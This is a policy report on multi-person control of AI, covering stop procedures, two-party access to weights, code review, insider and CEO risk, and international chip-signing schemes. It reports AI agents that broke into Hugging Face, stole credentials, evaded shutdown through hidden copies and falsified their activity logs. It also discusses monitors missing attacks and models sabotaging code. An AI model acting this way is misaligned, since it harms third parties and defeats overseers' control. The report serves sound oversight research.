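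| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Another alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, more than eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. If thirteen people had then taken sixteen minutes to authorise the stop, the delay would have been about 0.1 per cent longer. An instant stop on 19 July would still have come six days too late to help Hugging Face.

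The alert of 27 June came in time, but the people who received it decided not to stop the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. More approvers might have helped in June if one of them had insisted on stopping, but requiring thirteen people to agree to stop the test would have made a stop even less likely.

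Speed did matter on 19 July. Responders took five and a half hours to investigate the alert and begin stopping the tests. In that time the agents stole access tokens, read 956 entries in a store of secret credentials and took control of one of the underlying machines. They stole the tokens at 14:43, so a pause half an hour after the alert would have preceded the theft by more than two hours.

Carrying out the decision took longer still. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down too. Even if thirteen people vote to stop a system, the vote achieves little unless someone knows where all the copies are running.

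OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof. It now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity when a severe alert pages them, unless they can conclusively show within thirty minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing tools to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond. The company claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement, made after it had studied the attack.

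The same reversal would suit a thirteen-person scheme. One credible alarm could pause the system, and thirteen people would then have to agree before it resumed. If some of them had doubts or replied slowly, the system would stay paused longer rather than keep running while the danger continued.

### Permission that runs out

A stricter scheme lets a system run only while people keep renewing its permission. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid "operating license" to work, according to Axios. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It adds that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip had the mechanism.

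Renewal makes stopping much easier, because people who object only have to do nothing. Under a thirteen-of-twenty rule, eight approvers could stop the system by not renewing, because the other twelve would be too few to keep it running. The same number could have blocked it from starting.

The drawback is that permission can also lapse by accident. If thirteen of twenty people must renew it every day, and each is available 90% of the time, the chance that too few people will be available on any given day is about 0.04%, but the chance of at least one accidental lapse in a year is 14%. Renewing once a week cuts the yearly chance to about 2%. If there were only thirteen people and all of them had to renew every day, permission would lapse on about three days in four.

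Overlapping permissions reduce the risk of an accidental stop. If people still renew every day but each renewal lasts three days, the system stops only after three renewals in a row fail. Ordinary absences are then extremely unlikely to cause a lapse, though a storm that cut off everyone's telephones for three days still would. However, a dangerous system could also run for up to three days after people stopped approving it, so the scheme would still need a quick way to stop it.

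A lapse is most harmful when the event that keeps approvers away also makes the system essential. For example, a flood could cut off the people who renew an AI ambulance coordinator's permission to run, just as emergency calls increased. An attacker could also cause a lapse by jamming the approvers' telephones. Designers can reduce the harm by making the system fall back to a limited mode when its permission runs out. In that mode, the ambulance coordinator might finish the jobs in progress and hand new ones to human dispatchers.

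The internet's root key already depends on renewal, because its signatures expire. In April 2020, ICANN's board approved a ceremony without any of the outside officers who normally attend, because the signatures might otherwise have lapsed. The same could happen in any scheme whose permission runs out. Renewal is a real check only if people can tolerate a lapse. If a lapse would be disastrous, approvers are under heavy pressure to renew whatever they think, and their consent becomes a formality.

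### What the ban on automation should forbid

A complete ban on automation would make a nuclear reactor more dangerous. Its protection system shuts it down automatically when a measurement passes a safety limit, and an operator can also shut it down by hand. Some faults develop in seconds, and even the fastest rule in the table of waiting times takes 23 seconds on average.

Automatic shutdown fits the clause's purpose, because a protection system doesn't replace anyone's missing consent or keep a dangerous action going. People can still decide when to restart the reactor, and they have time to do it properly.

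A quorum rule can also apply to sensors. Suppose a reactor has four sensors, each with a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real danger. If any one sensor can shut the reactor down, the chance of a false shutdown is about 4%. If at least two must raise the alarm, that chance falls to 0.06%, and the chance that the system misses a real danger is about four in a million. As with human approvers, these two-sensor figures are much too low if the sensors share a fault.

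American policy insists that people carry out any decision to use nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for 2025 says AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use them. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions.

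The two cases are consistent, because a mistaken reactor shutdown is usually recoverable and a mistaken launch is not. A designer should therefore allow software to move a system towards its safer state but require people to move it away from that state. This rule is harder to apply where no state is clearly safe. Engineers cannot safely switch off an aircraft's controls in flight, and even a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down.

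Keeping a human in the loop may also mean very little. Cotton said in the same statement that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. A person could still make every decision while software determined what they saw and how long they had to think.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes three degrees of human involvement, using the example of software that plans a car journey. In *trivial monitoring*, the software offers one route, which the driver can only accept or ignore. In *endpoint action*, it offers several routes and the driver chooses one. In *involved interaction*, the software and the driver exchange questions and answers as often as necessary, and the outcome may be a train journey instead.

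By this classification, people who can only accept or reject a computer's plan are trivial monitors, whether there are thirteen of them or a hundred. They can block a bad plan but cannot improve it. Chiodo and colleagues expect involved interaction to be the most reliable because it gives people more chances to notice problems and apply their own values, though it also makes the outcome harder to predict. A yes-or-no vote may be enough when other people have written the plan, but when a computer has written it, the approvers should also be able to question it and demand alternatives.

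A workable version of the clause would treat different uses of software differently.

| What the software does | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starts or continues a dangerous action | A program supplies the thirteenth approval | Forbid it |
| Stops an action | Sensors shut down a reactor | Allow it where stopping is safer, and require people to approve a restart |
| Raises an alarm | A monitor pages the staff on call | Allow it, but let people act without an alarm |
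| Advises the approvers | An AI model summarises a proposal | Allow it for some approvers only |

People must be able to act without an alarm because alarms miss many attacks. Anthropic, another AI company, tested its automated monitoring against forty simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack on each trial, it would miss a given attack all ten times only about once in a thousand. Repeating the same automated check, like repeating the same human inspection, therefore tends to miss the same things again.

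AI-written advice leaves the decision with people, but one misleading summary could persuade every approver who relies on it. The system that writes the summary may also be the one asking for permission. In a scheme that requires thirteen of twenty approvers, at least eight could work from the original documents without AI advice. A false summary could then persuade at most twelve, one short of the threshold.

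## Multi-person control inside AI companies and in AI law

At least six kinds of action at an AI company could reasonably require more than one person's consent. The table lists them, with a suggested number of people for each. The numbers make stopping easier than starting, as with other machinery.

| Action | What could go wrong | Can the company undo it? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | A thief runs the model without any safeguards | No | Two people for access, more for a copy that leaves the company |
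| Starting a large training run | The company creates a model it cannot control | Yes, if it stops the run in time | Several people, some from outside the project |
| Changing a deployed model's instructions | Many users get altered answers at once | Mostly | Two people |
| Lifting a safeguard | The model helps someone make a weapon | Not once the user has the answer | At least two people, with an expiry date |
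| Approving code | Someone plants a back door | Only if somebody finds it | Two people who have both read the code |
| Shutting a model down | Customers lose a service they rely on | Usually | One or two people to stop it, more to restart it |

A threshold of thirteen approvers would suit only the rarest of these actions. If employees made fifty requests a day for access to model weights, and each approver spent five minutes per request, requiring one approver would take about four hours of staff time a day. Requiring thirteen would take about 54 hours, the work of nearly seven full-time employees.

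### Two people for the model weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of every system that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced AI models. Under this design, no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies could afford this, and that governments could require it of the companies they buy from.

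The company's later plans concentrated on the weights. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan to end standing high-level access to them, using multi-party authorisation and compulsory code review. It described a working system in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the security measures that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who wants access to the weights goes through four steps:

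1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. They write a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

This is dual control over access, but it falls short of NIST's two-person control because the second person does not have to watch what the first does next. An employee with a plausible reason could obtain permission honestly and then misuse the access alone.

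Anthropic's limits on outgoing data partly cover this gap. Model weights are very large files, so a slow connection makes them hard to steal unnoticed. If the weights take up one terabyte, the connection carries ten megabytes a second, and each permission lasts four hours, a thief could remove 144 gigabytes per permission and would need seven permissions to take everything. These figures are illustrative, and Anthropic described its own limits in 2025 as preliminary.

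### Which attackers the protections are meant to stop

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with Claude Opus 4. They are for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security measures are meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and "basic" insiders, from stealing the model's weights. They are not designed to stop "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

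That definition covers everyone who uses the two-party system. The rule still gives some protection, because a dishonest engineer would need a colleague's approval. But the company did not claim that its protections as a whole would stop such a person. The exclusion was new. According to Anthropic's record of changes, until 14 May 2025 the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

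In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND had proposed a different scale, which ranks security by the attackers it should be able to defeat.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should usually defeat |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations |
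| SL5 | The top cyber powers in their highest-priority operations |

The similar numbering is misleading, because RAND's third level includes insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out.

RAND's scale is still in use. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more potential uses.

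The 2026 policy also relies less on fixed levels. In it, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, because it thinks it is too early to specify every test and safeguard in advance. This lets a company replace a weak control with a better one, but outsiders can no longer simply check whether the company has put the controls it listed in place. For existing models, Anthropic promises protections at least as robust as ASL-3, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but the policy does not name two-party control as one of them.

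### What outsiders have checked

Most of this evidence is a company's description of its own controls, though Anthropic also reports outside audits, security certificates and simulated attacks by specialists. It says that audits of its early ASL-3 designs led to important suggestions for improvement. These reports are useful evidence that outsiders examined the design, but weaker evidence that employees follow the two-party rule every day.

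The NSA audit showed that a measure an organisation reports as complete may be only partly in place. Anthropic's 2025 report gives no figure for how often a second person refuses a request. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. The company could test its approvers by planting improper requests, then report how many were approved.

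Under the 2026 policy, an outside firm reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures improved safety. The company also publishes a *Risk Report* on the dangers of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review this report if a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request a review in other cases.

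Anthropic adopted its first safety framework in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. GovAI would rather companies be honest about their limits than make promises they will not keep, but it worries that competitors will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It expects the effect to depend on how Anthropic carries out the new policy.

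### An unauthorised change at xAI

A company can have a review rule that one person is still able to bypass. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. It did this even when they had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

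xAI blamed a change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before users type anything. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that somebody had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke xAI's internal policies, and whoever made it had "circumvented" the existing review process.

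xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident that February, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. A second unauthorised change within about three months suggests that the company had not made review unavoidable after the first. The explanation is xAI's own, and Engadget found nothing in it about what had happened to the staff involved.

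xAI responded in two ways. It published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review.

The promised checks matter more than publishing the prompts, as long as software enforces them. The machine that loads the prompt could reject any version that lacks valid signatures from two people, neither of whom can edit the list of approvers. Publication only helps people notice a bad change after it has happened, and only if the published text is the one Grok uses, which readers cannot easily confirm.

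Anthropic has built a prototype that addresses a similar problem with model weights by checking whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had replaced or altered the weights. The company reported in October 2026 that related checks on its internal traffic had found one rare, harmless fault. A comparable check on prompts could let an outside auditor confirm that the published instructions were the ones actually in use.

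### When AI writes the code

Requiring someone other than the author to approve each change to a program normally ensures that two people have read the change. If an AI model writes the change, the same rule may ensure only one human reader, or none. The table compares four arrangements.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People certain to have read it, if all do their jobs | People who must collude to plant a back door |
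|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | A colleague | 2 | 2 |
| AI, at an employee's request | A colleague | 1 | 2 |
| AI, at an employee's request | The same employee | 1 | 1 |
| AI, at an employee's request | Another AI model | 0 | 1, if the second model misses it |

In the third arrangement, the employee controls both the writing and the approval of the code, although it looks like two-party review because the author and the approver have different names. He can tell the AI to write a back door and then approve it himself. The simplest remedy is to treat whoever requested the code as its author, so that somebody else has to approve it.

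A second human reviewer also gives some protection against an AI model that inserts a fault without being asked to. But reviewers have limited time. An engineer who sets aside five hours a week to review ten changes can spend half an hour on each. If AI increases the number of changes to a hundred, that falls to three minutes, and each change gets far less checking even though it has the same number of approvals.

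By May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude, its own AI model, to help review routine code, especially in less sensitive files. It sped up re-checks of small updates to changes that reviewers had already approved. For code close to the model weights and security systems, the company required extra reviews of some changes and made particular teams responsible for critical files.

That division is sensible because it saves human attention for the code that could do the most damage. Small updates still deserve caution, because an attacker might submit a harmless change, wait for a careful reviewer to approve it, and then put the back door in a small update.

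Anthropic now relies more on its models to write important code. It considers the risk that they will carry out catastrophic sabotage "very low (though not negligible)". By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. AI could examine far more activity than human reviewers can. But closely related models might all miss the same fault, so some human reviewers should read the code before they see an AI model's assessment.

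AI agents also need rules after someone has approved their code. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. The expiry date stops an agent from running for years after its owner has moved to another job. A separate system should record what each agent does, because agents at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs during the incident that led to the Hugging Face attack.

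### Protecting the company from its own leaders

The controls described so far mainly stop employees and outsiders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the risk from the people in charge. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other staff, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. The leader of an AI company might also have exclusive access to its best models, or secretly train them to be loyal to him.

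Multi-person control would restore some of that lost resistance. If several people had to approve any change to a model's training or any use of a version without safeguards, a chief executive could not secretly make the company's AI serve his own ends. Anthropic accepts this principle in its recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate large amounts of research, it recommends controls and monitoring that would restrict every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO".

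Under Anthropic's existing approval process, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those two bodies must also approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies already create.

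Under a goal preserved in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the officer alone could allow temporary use of a new model inside the company before an audit of its behaviour was complete. The officer would "usually" do so if the company finished the audit and sought approval again within a reasonable time. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, but that alone does not show whether the practice has changed.

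One objection to relying on internal approvers is that they all work for the same chief executive. Suppose each employee independently has a 30% chance of refusing an improper order. If thirteen particular employees all had to agree, the order would succeed less than 1% of the time. But if the chief executive could replace anyone who refused, finding thirteen who agreed would take only about nineteen requests on average.

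Even then, five or six people would have refused and would know his plan. Their ability to warn others may protect the company more than their votes do. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these reports does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Someone outside the company would need to enforce these promises if the chief executive broke them.

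Formal power over a chief executive can also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, then had to reinstate him under pressure from employees and investors. Shreves writes in a personal blog post, *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem*, that the company's 2025 reorganisation left a safety committee with authority to halt model releases. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that appoints the company's directors, which should make it more independent than a group of managers. Shreves cautions that such mechanisms "exist on paper".

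### Named people who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a practical way to test such powers. They ask every AI company to state in public who can stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already running. A proper answer needs four things:

- the name of a person who is responsible for the decision
- the date when the arrangement took effect
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
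- a stop that the company has used or tested while outsiders watched, or an admission that it has done neither

The demand for one name is meant to prevent a committee from making decisions that no one answers for, which is a real danger with thirteen people. A company can name one person who answers for the decision and still require the others to consent. The record would then show who objected and who overruled them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the objectors' names from the public, so that junior employees could refuse without damaging their careers.

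They also think the people who can stop an action need to be independent of the company. Their model is the bank supervisor, who works inside a bank but does not depend on it for a salary and can eventually order it to act. They would create a similar team in each AI company, funded from a common pool. The person with the power to stop an action would not report to the chief executive, so the chief executive could not dismiss them. That power would cover a short published list of actions: starting very large training runs, releasing very capable models, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

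A company could publish its list of powers immediately, but giving an outsider binding power to stop its actions would require a contract, and making that power last would require a law. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no leading AI company that had said who outside the company could stop any of its actions.

The proposal addresses the weakness of internal approvers better than adding more employees would. It is untested in AI companies, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they draw on do not prove it would work. Their banking example shows one way it could fail. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

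### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers *remote biometric identification*, in which software identifies people from a distance by, for example, comparing faces on a station camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

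The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph. There is also a large exception for police, migration, border control and asylum work, where EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

The word "separately" is important because a second checker catches more of the first checker's mistakes when the two work independently. Suppose a system wrongly flags a hundred people in a day and a checker working alone misses 10% of wrong matches. One checker would leave ten people wrongly identified. An independent second checker would reduce that to one, but a second checker with high dependence on the first, in Swain and Guttmann's sense, would leave five or six.

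The Act does not guarantee that kind of independence. Its introductory text allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It also suggests that an automatic log of their separate checks could be enough evidence. As with nurses' double-checks, such a log cannot show that both people really looked.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, the new date for biometric and other "stand-alone" high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city council could therefore buy a system in November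 2027 and use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before this rule applied.

Article 14(5) is unusual because the two people must act before the decision, while many other protections apply afterwards. *The Law of Stop* gives the example of the AI Act's right to an explanation of a high-risk system's part in a decision. People can also complain to a regulator, which only has to take the complaint into account. From January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to request human review of a harmful decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

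Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure, but does not require a second person to use it. The button may also stop only one organisation's copy. A hospital that discovers a serious danger must suspend its own use and notify the supplier and the authorities, but *The Law of Stop* points out that the hospital has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

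## Shared control of AI between companies and states

A chief executive can dismiss keyholders who work for him, so the strongest check on an AI company may be a key held by a regulator, a rival company or a foreign government. Sharing keys may also slow a race to develop AI, because a company that can veto its rival's riskiest projects has less reason to rush its own.

Critch and Krueger describe a bargain between two imaginary developers, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute. Alpha worries about the risks Beta might take with a new AI technology, so it gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's. In the simplest version, the software runs only after people from both institutes enter their passwords.

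They add that a committee in charge of a powerful AI system needs somewhere private to talk. A member who suspects the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could find out and make itself harder to stop before the others agree.

The table sets out six ways of sharing control between institutions.

| Mechanism | Who holds the keys | What they unlock | Threshold | What a refusal does |
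|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged vetoes | Rival developers | Each developer's use of a system | All | Stops that use |
| Signed training runs | Regulators, auditors or an international body | One large training run | All | Prevents the run |
| Chip-rule updates | Major states or groups of states | New rules for AI chips | All | Leaves the old rules in force until they expire |
| Divided weights | Separate data centres | Each answer from the model | All | Stops the model working |
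| Encrypted model | Custodians with shares of a key | The model's inputs and outputs | Any *k* of *n* | Cuts off the model if enough custodians refuse |
| Collective off switch | Member states | A shutdown | A minority, such as six of twenty | Has no effect if six others agree to stop |

### Signing a training run

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) suggest that several parties share control over starting very large training runs. AI chips would begin a job only if every required party had signed it cryptographically. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the signing keys. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

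A lock on AI chips has been compared to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The comparison overstates what the nuclear locks do. They keep out people without authority but do not add a second person to the president's decision. A lock on AI chips would add other decision-makers only if each party controlled its own key independently.

Somebody must also decide which training runs need a signature. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes to the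 agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. A thirteen-person rule would give more people a say and make changes slower.

The proposal also bans groups of more than sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of their top speed would take about 24 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly seven years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore evade the approval rule within a month, but would find it very hard to break the ban above the upper threshold.

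The signers need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the developer may want to keep the details secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial that suggests a partial solution. The privacy-software group OpenMined put GPT-2, supplied by Anthropic, and test questions from the UK AI Safety Institute into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The institute could test the model without seeing its weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions. The test took less than two hours. However, the model and the questions were already public, so the trial put no real secrets at risk. Approving a training run is also harder than testing a finished model, because the signers have to judge a model that does not exist yet.

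### Chips that obey several states

An agreement could instead control the rules that chips follow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, introduces a security system for AI chips called flexHEG. A secure processor would check what the chip was doing and could block work that broke the rules, while a protective enclosure would make tampering difficult or obvious.

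A companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), explains how states could share control of those rules.

1. The manufacturer builds the public keys of several major states, or groups of states, into each device.
2. The device accepts new rules only if all of them have signed.
3. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months.
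4. If the states cannot agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

If nobody extends the rules, the chip locks or falls back to a restrictive *baseline* that still allows small computations.

If every party must sign, one cautious party can prevent a training run, but one reckless state can also block a new safety rule for chips. The study acknowledges that the state most willing to take risks would largely determine how strict the rules are, and that adding more states would probably make this problem worse.

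Powerful states might reject a quorum because it would remove that veto. If there are 20 votes in total and changing the rules takes 13, a state needs 8 votes to block a change alone. Three states could not all have a veto, because they would need 24 votes between them. If changing the rules took 15 votes, each state would need only 6 to block a change, so all three could have a veto.

Another companion study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), includes a short program that counts the signatures and allows an update to change the list of signers. Under a thirteen-of-twenty rule, thirteen signers could therefore remove the other seven. Changes to the list should need every signer's consent, even if ordinary updates do not.

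Like any other key, a state's key does not show how many people agreed to its use. A scheme that needs thirteen human approvers would therefore have to require several people within each state to act together to use its key.

### Dividing or encrypting the model

States could also divide the model's weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a design in which an internationally monitored data centre runs a small but essential part of the model, such as one *layer* (a single stage in its calculations). Other data centres, possibly secret ones, run the rest. If the monitored centre stops running its part, the model stops working everywhere.

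The weakness is that the other data centres hold nearly the whole model. If a model has a hundred layers of equal size and the monitored centre keeps one, the other centres hold 99% of the weights. Someone with those weights might be able to train a replacement layer for much less than the cost of training a new model.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers whether a joint project between allies could keep its model's weights in one highly secure computing cluster or send them to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt the model for local use. Local copies would make the service faster, but each recipient would have a complete model, so a partner that later withdrew its consent could not stop the others from using their copies.

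Encryption could in theory prevent anyone from having a usable copy of a model. In one thought experiment, a company trains and runs a model under *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Twenty custodians each hold a share of the key, and any thirteen acting together can submit a question or read an answer. A thief who copied the weights could not use them without the key. If the model became dangerous, eight custodians could make it permanently unusable by destroying their shares.

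In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) noted that cryptographic methods for training a model securely across several parties were very inefficient and could not yet scale to the most advanced models. If encryption made every calculation a thousand times as slow, a three-month training run would take 250 years.

Even with unlimited computing power, the custodians would limit how many questions the model could answer. If collecting thirteen approvals took five minutes and the custodians handled one question at a time, the model could answer at most 288 questions a day. The custodians would also have to read the decrypted answers to judge whether the model was dangerous, which would give the model a chance to persuade them. A locked power switch in the server room would be a much cheaper way to let several people stop the model, but it would not protect stolen weights.

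### A veto as a bargaining weapon

A state could refuse to sign because it wants something unrelated to safety, such as the end of a trade dispute. Threatening to refuse would be most effective if a refusal could lock everyone's chips, because a lockdown would hurt some states far more than others. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A complete lockdown would therefore shut down fifteen times as much computing power in the United States as in the European Union.

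Letting states extend the old rules weakens this threat, but it is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should require. If three states share control and two must sign, any two can threaten the third by refusing together. If one signature is enough, states can't threaten each other this way, but a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips.

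*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers two partial remedies. Chips could report which rules they were using, though a state might hide some chips and claim they had been lost in transit. Or each state could keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and does not approve two conflicting sets of rules. The study leaves the details of that device to further research.

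The study also discusses treating the veto as desirable, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all the main parties. This is more reasonable if a refusal stops only research. Chips in hospitals and banks could fall back to baseline rules that let them run existing models but not develop new ones. A state could then block a dangerous project without shutting down essential services, and would gain less by threatening to refuse. However, according to the study, baseline rules would probably be very difficult to build into early versions.

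### Seized hardware and secret bypasses

A government can send soldiers to seize a data centre no matter who holds the keys, but how they can use the chips depends on what the key holders have signed. If the chips need only a general licence that is valid for three months, the soldiers might have almost three months of unrestricted use. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s running at 30% of their top speed could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 230 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. They would pass that limit in just over nine hours. A licence should therefore specify the job it permits, so that seized chips would not run any other large job.

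The soldiers could then try to disable the locks. Tampering with chips one at a time would be slow, but a software flaw could let them unlock a very large number at once. A state that found such a flaw could keep it secret, use its own chips freely and refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw, while its rivals remained bound by the rules.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to estimate when breaking an agreement would be worthwhile. It gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and victory in an AI race a value of 1.5. Defeat and catastrophe both have a value of 0. If an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of breaking the agreement is

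1.5 × 0.9 × (the chance of winning) = 1.35 × (the chance of winning)

This is greater than 1 only if the state that breaks the agreement first has more than a 74% chance of winning. If victory is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough.

The study treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, which it acknowledges is unrealistic. If defeat had a value of 0.3, the 74% figure would fall to about 68%. The conclusion that cooperation is stable therefore depends heavily on how much states want to win, which nobody can measure well.

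Under the model, a weaker agreement, in which chips report their activity but do not block anything, may also have an advantage. If one state cheats and the others notice, they can respond immediately, so the cheating state gains only a small lead. Locked chips are harder to misuse, but a state with a secret bypass could get ahead while its rivals were still trying to unlock theirs.

Some dangerous work doesn't need a large group of chips, so an agreement on large training runs would not cover it. For example, Sastry and colleagues report that researchers used one graphics chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights.

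### States without a key

States that have no say may build their own systems. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying countries access to chips encourages smuggling and, over time, separate supply chains that the states restricting access cannot control.

Some countries already have reason to worry about depending on American AI, because from their point of view one government holds a veto over their access. In January 2025 the United States placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time and gave preferential access to eighteen close allies, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It later withdrew these rules but kept the legal powers behind them. In 2026 users abroad lost access to one widely used model, and regained it on 1 July under tighter restrictions.

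Building an alternative would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China across every part of AI, from chips to finished products. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) calls complete self-reliance "an illusion and unachievable".

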